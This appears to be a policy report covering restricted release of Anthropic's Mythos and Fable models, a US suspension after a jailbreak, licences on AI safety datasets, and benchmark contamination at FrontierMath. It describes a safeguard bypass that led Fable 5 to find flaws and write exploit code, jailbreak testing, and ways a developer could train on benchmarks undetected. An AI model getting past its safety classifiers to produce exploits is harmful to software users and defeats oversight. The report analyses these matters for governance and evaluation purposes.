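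Fable differs from Mythos mainly in its classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. When they flag a request in an area such as hacking or biology, the older and weaker model Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to also catch many harmless requests. With this "safety margin", somebody who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. In early data, the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

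In April, users needed approval to access the model at all. From June, they needed it only to use the model without some of its filters, while the public used the same weights through a classifier. Meta could not have done this with LLaMA, because anyone who holds the weights can run them without the filter.

Several groups attacked the safeguards before the launch. Participants in a public bounty scheme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly worded and disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic reported this itself and released the model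 anyway, arguing that no developer can rule out such jailbreaks completely, so the aim should be to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

Both models in the wider release cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half what Anthropic had charged for the Preview.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

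The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified some software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, which would mean the bypass gave attackers no new capability.

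In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also thought that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied across the industry.

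The suspension also affected defenders. The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, and *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers kept it, including the security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA, which had reportedly gained access only that month, lost it. An approved user's access to a hosted model depends on the developer's goodwill and, as ENISA found, on the government of the developer's home country.

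On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put their number at over 100. Fable 5 remained restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). For those few days, officials were evidently more comfortable relying on a list of known American users than on a filter.

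Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what the suspension achieved beyond fixing one narrow weakness and making Anthropic more cooperative. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

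### A scale for judging failures

Nobody in the industry had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The technique takes an attacker far beyond existing tools, including other AI models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
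| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique |

In a later draft, Anthropic explained how the four scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick repair is possible, but may never lower it.

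If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass that led to the export controls would score 0, because other available models could do the same things. A shared scale would have given both sides a specific claim to dispute, though the government might still have disagreed.

The choice of baseline is debatable. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover this flaw before anyone knew of it would be serious, while the same behaviour today would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but it also makes a developer's failures look milder as its competitors release more dangerous models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that happened, a complete failure of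 Fable's filter might score quite low even though the filter had not improved.

The scale also depends on people reporting what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers often provide no clear way to do this, and that its contributors had to rely on personal contacts. It contrasts Anthropic's open reporting scheme for cyber jailbreaks with its closed one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and suggests that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does.

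### From chosen partners to applicants

After July, Anthropic widened access to Mythos in two ways. The first was to put the model inside other products. In August it began running Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, and started working with security companies to build the model into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has much less scope for misuse. This is plausible, though a list of unrepaired flaws in widely shared software would also help an attacker.

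The second was an application process. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened Mythos models to security professionals who pass vetting, in three tiers. The lowest tier covers defensive work and accepts individuals, who must show government identification. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and it allows them to develop exploits. The highest tier is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it together with the US government. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

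| Date in 2026 | Public version | Version for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | None | Mythos Preview, for about 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for those who had the Preview |
| 12 June | Suspended | Mythos 5 suspended; some keep the Preview |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Mythos 5, for over 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Mythos 5, with wider access under discussion |
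| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted partners |
| 6 October | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, for vetted applicants, including individuals |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for vetted applicants |

The filter on the public version loosened over the same period. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Anthropic called this an improvement in its safeguards, and it may well have been, since the company had said from the start that it was blocking too much. But outsiders can't tell from a fall in interruptions alone whether the classifiers have become more accurate or more permissive. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure to reduce interruptions. Joseph Perla, founder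 of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had never before left the institute, which tested Mythos 5 in July, out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access.

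By December 2026, Mythos had become a regular product line sold only to approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, under a third of the Preview's price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same price for the public version, which still passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Anthropic therefore no longer charges more per token for the restricted version.

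### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI has adopted much the same arrangement. According to Axios, only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's comparison of test results includes a separate OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber.

The two companies differed most in April, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public even for uses unrelated to hacking. Willison said OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws, and wished OpenAI had joined Glasswing because it was likely to have stronger models soon. Defenders keep their head start only until another developer releases a comparable model, and no single company can prevent that by restricting access to its own.

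Since June, both companies have mainly restricted the less filtered use of their models. Both decide for themselves who counts as a defender, although the US government now takes part in Anthropic's most sensitive decisions. A rejected security researcher can reapply to Anthropic or try a competitor, but members of the public, who would suffer if either company approved the wrong person, have no similar recourse.

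### Did Anthropic keep its condition?

Anthropic kept to its statement about Mythos Preview by never releasing that model generally, and it moved the model's users to a successor. This matters little, because Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger, and Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more filters. The important condition is the one about safeguards.

There is a good case that Anthropic met it. The company tried its safeguards on weaker models first, as it had said it would. Opus 4.6 did not block hacking requests, but later Opus models did. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before Fable's launch. Outsiders spent many hours attacking the safeguards, and by the end of June none had found a universal jailbreak. The bypass that alarmed the government seems to have unlocked only things that weaker models could also do. Anthropic also accepted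 a product that annoyed its customers, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply looking for an excuse to sell.

The timing is harder to defend. On 2 June Anthropic said it had yet to develop adequate safeguards, and on 9 June it released a model that relied on them. It may have finished the work in between, but the safeguards must have existed in some form on 2 June, because the company has also said that outside testers attacked Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. "Yet to develop" may have meant "yet to finish", but few readers would have taken it that way. An organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June, expecting months of private access, had a week before everyone else could use a filtered version of a similar model, and after that it kept its lead over attackers only to the extent that the filter worked.

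Anthropic also decided for itself whether its safeguards were adequate, and it had a great deal of money at stake. It had been valued at $965 billion in May, and Bove reported that it had recently filed papers for a stock market listing and was racing OpenAI to sell shares. It expected competitors to catch up within a year. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to find the safeguards adequate, though this doesn't show that they were inadequate. Because it had never said what "adequate" meant, nobody could hold it to a standard.

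An outside judge is not necessarily better. The US government stopped the release without publishing its reasons, then allowed it again after 18 days and a fairly small technical change. Either judge would have been easier to trust if Anthropic had said in April which tests the safeguards had to pass and who would run them. Without that, the condition's outcome is "impossible to check from outside", even though most of the evidence on hacking suggests the safeguards were good enough.

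## Safety datasets and their licences

The maker of a public dataset cannot switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Mythos. Once people have downloaded the data, the maker can influence how they use it only through the licence and any guidance it has written. Anthropic released its best-known safety dataset with both, and the two differ on how the data should be used.

### Anthropic's red-team data

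Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke AI assistants it had built for research and pick the more harmful of two replies, the task on which it based its harmlessness training. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that they let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

In August 2022 Anthropic published the resulting 38,961 attacks as part of HH-RLHF, a collection on GitHub that also contains the preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness from Bai and colleagues' work on the assistant. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Few others could afford this, so Ganguli and colleagues considered the release a public good. They thought it suited Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors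 must also weigh a stated public purpose.

The research restriction is in the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origin and uses. Ganguli and colleagues wrote there that the data were "intended for research purposes" and that people should use them only for research and for building classifiers that detect harmful text. They also asked people not to use the data to train more harmful models. The datasheet doesn't name a licence. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* entry in AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset catalogue, lists the licence as MIT, which allows commercial use.

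| Text | What it asks | Who could object to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Research notice in the datasheet | Use the data only for research or harmlessness classifiers, and not to train more harmful models | Anthropic, in public, but with no obvious legal claim |
| MIT licence | Keep the copyright and permission notices on every copy | Anthropic, in court, if copyright covers the data |
| Instructions to the crowdworkers | Anthropic will use the data for research to make AI models less harmful, and may publish transcripts without names | The crowdworkers |

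A company that builds HH-RLHF into a product and keeps the notices has done everything the licence requires. If Anthropic objected that this was not research, the company could point out that Anthropic had expressly allowed people to sell the data.

The notice and the licence conflict less than they seem to. Companies do research too, and a harmlessness classifier is something a company would put in a commercial chatbot. When Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against releasing the data, they worried that people would train harmful agents, publicise the nastiest examples or exploit weaknesses in deployed systems. They did not list commercial use as a concern. They seem to have written the notice to prevent harm rather than profit, but the MIT licence also allows the harmful uses they worried about.

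The crowdworkers can more plausibly claim that they relied on the research purpose. Anthropic paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and many said that making AI less harmful motivated them. They knew that strangers might read their transcripts. According to the datasheet, Anthropic told them about research and possible publication, which is not quite the same as telling them that anyone could sell their words. Perhaps few would have minded, but Anthropic could easily have mentioned it.

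Commercial developers have used the attacks at least for testing. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues examined the documents that companies published with 29 leading models and found three that reported results on Anthropic's red-team data. Testing a product before launch could be research or ordinary quality control, and Anthropic's research notice doesn't make clear which. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders can't check what effect the notice has had.

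### What a user of the data gets

Two years after HH-RLHF was released, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited its preference data in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They took a random tenth of the harmlessness conversations, about 4,200, and read the reply that the crowdworker had judged less harmful. The model had refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request in only 11.8% of cases. In 44.5% it had failed to answer properly, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% of replies were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse.

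Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers which reply was more harmful, so these figures are not evidence that they made mistakes. A preference model can learn from a choice between two bad answers, but problems arise when somebody treats the preferred replies as good answers for a model to copy. The audit is also limited, because the researchers sorted the conversations themselves and only one of them judged each conversation.

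Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on HH-RLHF, choosing ones with little previous safety training so that any change would come from the dataset. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused fewer than 2% of unsafe requests, while those trained on the full dataset refused between 44% and 63%. But refusals of safe requests also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. One model refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American" and 20% of those containing "older", probably because some groups' names appear more often in the attacks than in the ordinary requests for help. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt mentioned such groups, two of the three models refused fewer safe requests.

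A developer could therefore follow the licence and still ship a chatbot that treats some users worse than others. The datasheet warns that the data do not cover every kind of harm, but the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to pass that warning on.

By the time of the audit, people had used the safety dataset HH-RLHF to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cited Anthropic's work and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to compare methods of training on human preferences, or cited it as background.

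### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

A group at Peking University released safety data on stricter terms. *BeaverTails* describes 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 361,903 expert comparisons, meant to encourage research on safety alignment. The group rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so developers can decide how to balance them.

*A Few Steps Further* lists the BeaverTails dataset as non-commercial, but Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of code repositories, lists the BeaverTails GitHub repository under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Most likely Apache 2.0 covers the code and the non-commercial terms cover the data. A careful reader can work this out, but a program that collects one label per project would record all of BeaverTails as available for commercial use.

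*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents the same group's next dataset, a sibling of BeaverTails with 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs. The labels cover 19 kinds of harm, from insults to human trafficking, at three levels of severity. Each dataset has its own licence, so the BeaverTails terms do not automatically apply to this one. Meta's terms may also restrict its use, because the answers came from versions of Meta's Llama models, and the terms for Llama 2 forbade using it to improve a rival language model. A company that trained a different model on these answers might have to comply with Meta's terms as well as the university's.

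It is hard to say whether anyone has broken the non-commercial terms of BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues report that people downloaded the dataset 439,870 times in its first year or so, and that Meta used it for "risk control in deployment" with Llama 3, which businesses can use. If they are right, Meta may have had separate permission, used the data only for testing, or ignored the terms. Ji and colleagues present the dataset's uptake as an achievement, which suggests that they did not feel wronged, but it doesn't show which of these happened. Compliance with these terms is also "impossible to check from outside".

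The case shows that non-commercial terms can work against the purpose of safety data. Ji and colleagues hoped PKU-SafeRLHF would help people deploy language models safely, and used it to train a filter that classified answers as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, compared with 88% for a filter from Meta. Companies do most of the deploying, so a non-commercial licence that works as intended keeps safety data out of many of the products where it would do the most good, unless the maker offers companies another way to get it.

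### Most safety datasets allow commercial use

Few safety datasets prohibit commercial use, as BeaverTails does. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 publicly available safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. MIT was the most common licence, with 58 datasets. Another 23 used Apache 2.0, and 43 used some variant of a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. Only 15 prohibited commercial use. If these 15 are among the 43, then 109 datasets, or about three quarters, had a licence that lets people sell products built on them.

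A further 15 datasets had no licence. By default the creator keeps all rights, so a dataset without a licence is legally the most restricted kind, though people often assume they can use it however they like. Röttger and colleagues wrote to the makers of such datasets, and at least five then added a licence, which suggests that some of the omissions were oversights.

Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, has published a list of the open datasets in its platform:

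| Dataset | Contents | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Requests that a responsible model should refuse | Apache 2.0 |
| Aegis / Nemotron Content Safety V2 | 33,416 conversations with safety labels | Creative Commons, with credit |
| HarmBench | Tests of harmful behaviour | MIT |
| CySecBench | About 12,662 prompts on cyberattacks | MIT |

All four licences allow commercial use, and Mindgard credits the datasets' makers by naming the datasets. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are not on the list, but neither is HH-RLHF, so the company evidently had other criteria besides the licence. The makers of the four datasets have no grounds to feel cheated merely because Mindgard charges for its platform, since they chose licences that allow this.

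Licences can also get lost before anybody trains a model. Of the 59 safety datasets in the 2024 review, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones. QHarm, a set of harmful questions, comes entirely from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A researcher who samples an older dataset has to carry its terms over to the new one, and someone who finds the new dataset may never look at the original.

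### How often restrictions survive reuse

James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada have run the largest audits of what happens next. For the earlier one, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected details of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them. A mention could be just a comment, so they analysed each program's structure to confirm that it ran the model. They then scanned the licence files of the 136,375 repositories that remained.

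They then compared each dataset's label with those of the models trained on it, and each model's label with those of the applications that used it. The table shows how often the licence stayed in the same category. Share-alike licences require people who adapt a work to share the result on the same or compatible terms.

| Category | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
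| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |

At the second step, only 0.4% of applications kept licences written specially for AI models, the lowest rate for any type of licence. These licences often ban uses such as surveillance.

Multiplying the two non-commercial rates gives an idea of how often the restriction would last all the way:

0.207 × 0.067 ≈ 0.014, or about 1.4%

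If 1,000 models came from non-commercial datasets, about 207 would still have a non-commercial label. If each of those 207 models had one application, about 14 of the applications would also have a non-commercial label. This is a rough estimate, because the study measured the two rates on different sets of links. In the second step, many makers of non-commercial models chose the restriction themselves rather than inheriting it from a dataset. The estimate assumes that application developers are equally likely to keep a restriction wherever it came from, but those using a model whose maker respected the dataset's terms may be more careful than average. It also assumes one application per model, although a popular model can have thousands and most have few.

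The group's July 2026 study avoided this problem by following whole chains of reuse. Of its 232,270 chains, 62.3% included at least one artifact with no declared licence. The researchers measured survival on the other 87,639. For one category of licence, the calculation is:

survival rate = chains where both the dataset and the application have the category ÷ chains where the dataset has it

Share-alike terms applied to the dataset in 15,678 chains from dataset to application, and they still appeared on the application in 739, a survival rate of 4.7%. For datasets with several kinds of obligation, a stricter measure counts only the chains that keep all of them. Wikipedia's text has two kinds, and both survived in 86 of the 4,849 chains that started with it, or 1.8%.

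The 95.1% survival rate for permissive licences is weak evidence that developers follow datasets' licences, because about nine in ten of the licences on GitHub applications in the 2025 audit were permissive anyway. If developers ignored datasets' licences and labelled their applications as they usually do, permissive terms would still appear to survive about 90% of the time. The rates for categories with heavier obligations are more informative. All are below 7%, which suggests that developers seldom adjust their labels to fit a dataset's terms.

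Jewitt and colleagues think that when developers can't satisfy a licence restriction, they often label their work with a permissive licence or list no licence. The licence for wukong100m, a dataset in their 2026 study, forbids commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models built on the dataset has a comparable restriction.

The two audits differ on where most of the loss happens. In 2025 the researchers pointed to the step from model to application, where 84.9% of the conflicts they found came from developers dropping AI-specific licences. In 2026 they found more loss between dataset and model. The 2026 study included only models with declared training data, which probably explains much of the difference. The step from dataset to model matters more to somebody who releases a safety dataset, because an application's developer cannot respect a restriction that the model's maker has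 already removed.

### What the audits cannot show

Some of the label changes in both audits may have been lawful, since a company could have bought separate permission or used the data in a way that needed none. The number of conflicts also depends on which rules the researchers apply. Jewitt and colleagues found in 2025 that 35.5% of the links between models and applications broke the model's terms under their own rules. The figure was 3.2% under rules from the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% under rules from an earlier academic study. Most of the gap comes from the AI-specific licences, which the older rules were not designed to handle.

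Correcting licence labels would reveal some conflicts without resolving them, such as when a business sells an application that uses a model trained on a non-commercial dataset. Such cases made up 14.2% of the conflicts between datasets and models in the 2025 study.

The makers of the 7.1% of models that declare their training data might be more conscientious than average, in which case the true survival rates are even lower, or less conscientious, in which case the rates are higher. The audits also don't separate safety datasets from the rest, and the most influential datasets in them are general ones, such as Wikipedia's text and the image collection ImageNet. Nothing in the way people share safety data would protect its licences better, and the BeaverTails repository shows that they can be just as confusing. A researcher who picks a safety dataset may, however, read its terms more carefully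 than someone downloading a standard image collection.

### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley's doubts about licences for model weights largely apply to safety datasets too. If copyright doesn't forbid a use, nobody needs a licence for it, so the licence's conditions have little force.

US law generally requires a human author for copyright. In HH-RLHF, people wrote the requests but models wrote the replies. In PKU-SafeRLHF, models wrote all the answers and at least 77.6% of the questions. The rest is mostly people's judgements about which answers are harmful, along with the selection and arrangement of the material. Copyright protects these weakly, if at all, so a dataset's makers have less control through their licence when they rely more on AI to write it.

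Even where copyright covers the text, training on it may be lawful without a licence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court held in 2025 that training models on copyrighted books was fair use, which needs no permission. If that reasoning extended to safety datasets, a company could train a commercial model on BeaverTails regardless of its licence terms. Even if the maker of a free dataset could sue, it might struggle to show that it had lost money.

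The main reply is that courts do enforce open licences. Jewitt and colleagues cite a 2023 ruling in which a court in Milan held that a company that broke the terms of a permissive software licence lost its permission retroactively, so its commercial distribution became infringement. That case was about software, where copyright protection is much more certain. *Bartz*, however, is a decision by a single trial court, and the court did not accept fair use as a defence for acquiring and keeping pirated copies of the books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Fair use may therefore protect training on data without protecting how a company obtained it.

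Licence terms can also influence companies that would probably win in court. The legal research company Ross Intelligence closed because of the cost of defending a copyright suit over its training data, long before a final judgment. A business with lawyers and something to lose may prefer a dataset with clear terms to an argument about fair use. NVIDIA seems to have respected the research-only terms on Microsoft's data by putting a non-commercial licence on NV-Embed-v2.

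The reply is convincing for large, cautious companies, but much less so for small or anonymous developers who don't disclose their training data. The dataset's maker would have trouble finding out whom to sue. In practice, a non-commercial licence mostly keeps out the companies that take licences seriously, which are probably also the ones most likely to use safety data well. Anthropic's MIT licence avoids this problem, but leaves the company no legal means of stopping anyone from using its red-team attacks to train a more harmful model.

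## Benchmarks and the promise not to train on them

Makers of safety datasets mostly want people to train on them, but makers of benchmarks usually don't, because training on the questions makes the scores unreliable. Such training is hard to prevent, since anything that can grade a model's answers can also be used to train it.

### How a test becomes a reward

Suppose a developer asks a model eight times for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. A short program called a verifier marks each reply by comparing it with the correct answer, 9. Two of the replies are right. If the developer only wants to evaluate the model, it records a score of 25% and stops there.

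To train the model, the developer keeps the eight attempts and treats the marks as rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the general method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and moves on to the next question. Over thousands of questions, the model may learn better ways to reason. If it sees the same few questions repeatedly, it may just memorize their answers, such as the 9 in this example.

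To train a model on a benchmark with reinforcement learning, a developer needs questions of the right difficulty and their final answers, but not worked solutions. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) explains that under pass-or-fail marking, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. *LegoEnv* (2026) therefore used mainly tasks that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts. A hard new benchmark that the best models solve only sometimes also produces this mix of passes and failures, so it is most useful for training at about the time when it is most informative as a test.

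Benchmarks whose questions have no single right answer can also supply a training reward. HealthBench scores each answer to a health question against a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses this scoring rule as a reward. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that apply, with negative weights for bad behaviour, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

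Developers call a set of tasks with its scoring software an environment. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes evaluations and training environments as "two sides of the same coin" and says that designing a good evaluation is most of the work of building an environment. The software behind the model in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) uses the same code to run and score attempts in both evaluation and training. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

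### What OpenAI bought

FrontierMath measures capability, not safety, but the terms between its maker, Epoch AI, and its funder, OpenAI, are unusually well documented.

Epoch introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Existing models solved at most 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2%. The Decoder reported that Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a footnote to an updated version of its paper. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, but many did not know that an AI company would receive them.

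After a contractor complained publicly in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI later clarified that it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, had asked before the November launch, and had received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But it acknowledged that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

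OpenAI owned the questions it had commissioned. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the test whenever it liked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test their models.

OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch's clarification explains ownership and access in some detail but does not mention this agreement. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, went further than the agreement required and wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". McAleese also pointed out that hard benchmarks are valuable to a developer only if they stay uncontaminated, which gives OpenAI a selfish reason to keep its word.

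A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* worried that OpenAI could use FrontierMath to guide development without training on it. The company could test versions of a process reward model, an AI system that scores the individual steps of a solution, and keep whichever judged FrontierMath solutions best. It could then use that version to train a model on entirely different problems. This would improve the model without breaking the promise not to train on FrontierMath. If McAleese's statement is accurate, OpenAI did not do this for o1 or o3, but the statement does not cover later models.

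### The missing held-out set

Besiroglu's apology referred to a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing one. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch then clarified that it was finalising a set of 50 problems and would give OpenAI the problem statements but not the solutions.

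In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messaging "muddled" and objected that OpenAI would still own and see the problem statements, so the test would not use problems new to the company. The objection has some force, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems and would then have the answers. Withholding solutions protects well against accidental training on published answers, but less well against an owner who decides to cheat.

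Epoch later tested the released version of o3, which scored lower than OpenAI had announced. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch's result matched a lower bound that OpenAI had also published in December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better set-up, or a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). The released model also differed from the one in the announcement. A drop in score between two tests is therefore poor evidence of a leak, and comparing scores on exposed and held-out problems in the same test is better.

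### How large a leak a held-out set can detect

Suppose there are 250 exposed questions and 50 held-out ones, equally hard, and a model's true accuracy is 25%. Even an honest model will score somewhat differently on the two sets by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation for a set of n questions and accuracy p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

- Exposed questions: √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250) ≈ 2.7 percentage points
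- Held-out questions: √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.1 points
- Gap between the two scores: √(2.7² + 6.1²) ≈ 6.7 points

At the usual 95% level, the gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × 6.7 ≈ 13 points.

This threshold is high. A model that memorised some answers would have got about a quarter of those questions right anyway, so each memorised answer adds only about three quarters of a correct answer on average. The table shows approximate results for leaks of different sizes.

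| Answers memorised, out of 250 | Expected gap | Chance that the gap exceeds the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 points | 11% |
| 44 | 13 points | 50% |
| 63 | 19 points | 80% |
| 100 | 30 points | 99% |

A held-out set of this size would easily have caught the worst possibility in the o3 case. If o3 could solve only 2% of the problems on its own and had memorised the answers behind the rest of its score, it would have got about one of the 50 held-out problems right, and the gap would have been about 23 points. But a developer could leak more than 40 answers into training and still have an even chance of passing. The check would miss a leak that raised the score by five points about nine times in ten, and a gain of that size may matter to a company that wants to announce a record.

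Holding out more questions lowers the threshold, but only to a limit. Splitting the questions into 150 exposed and 150 held out would lower it to about 10 points. With 250 exposed questions, it would not fall below about 5 points even if the number held out were unlimited, because the score on the exposed set is also uncertain.

### What the FrontierMath scores show

By 2026, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in its main set (Tiers 1–3) and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 main-set problems and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had the statements and solutions for 28 Tier 4 problems. Epoch withheld both for the other 20, which partly answers Romer's objection.

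Epoch AI also reported Tier 4 results by set for two earlier models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro figures combine two runs.

| Model and problems | Solutions known to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
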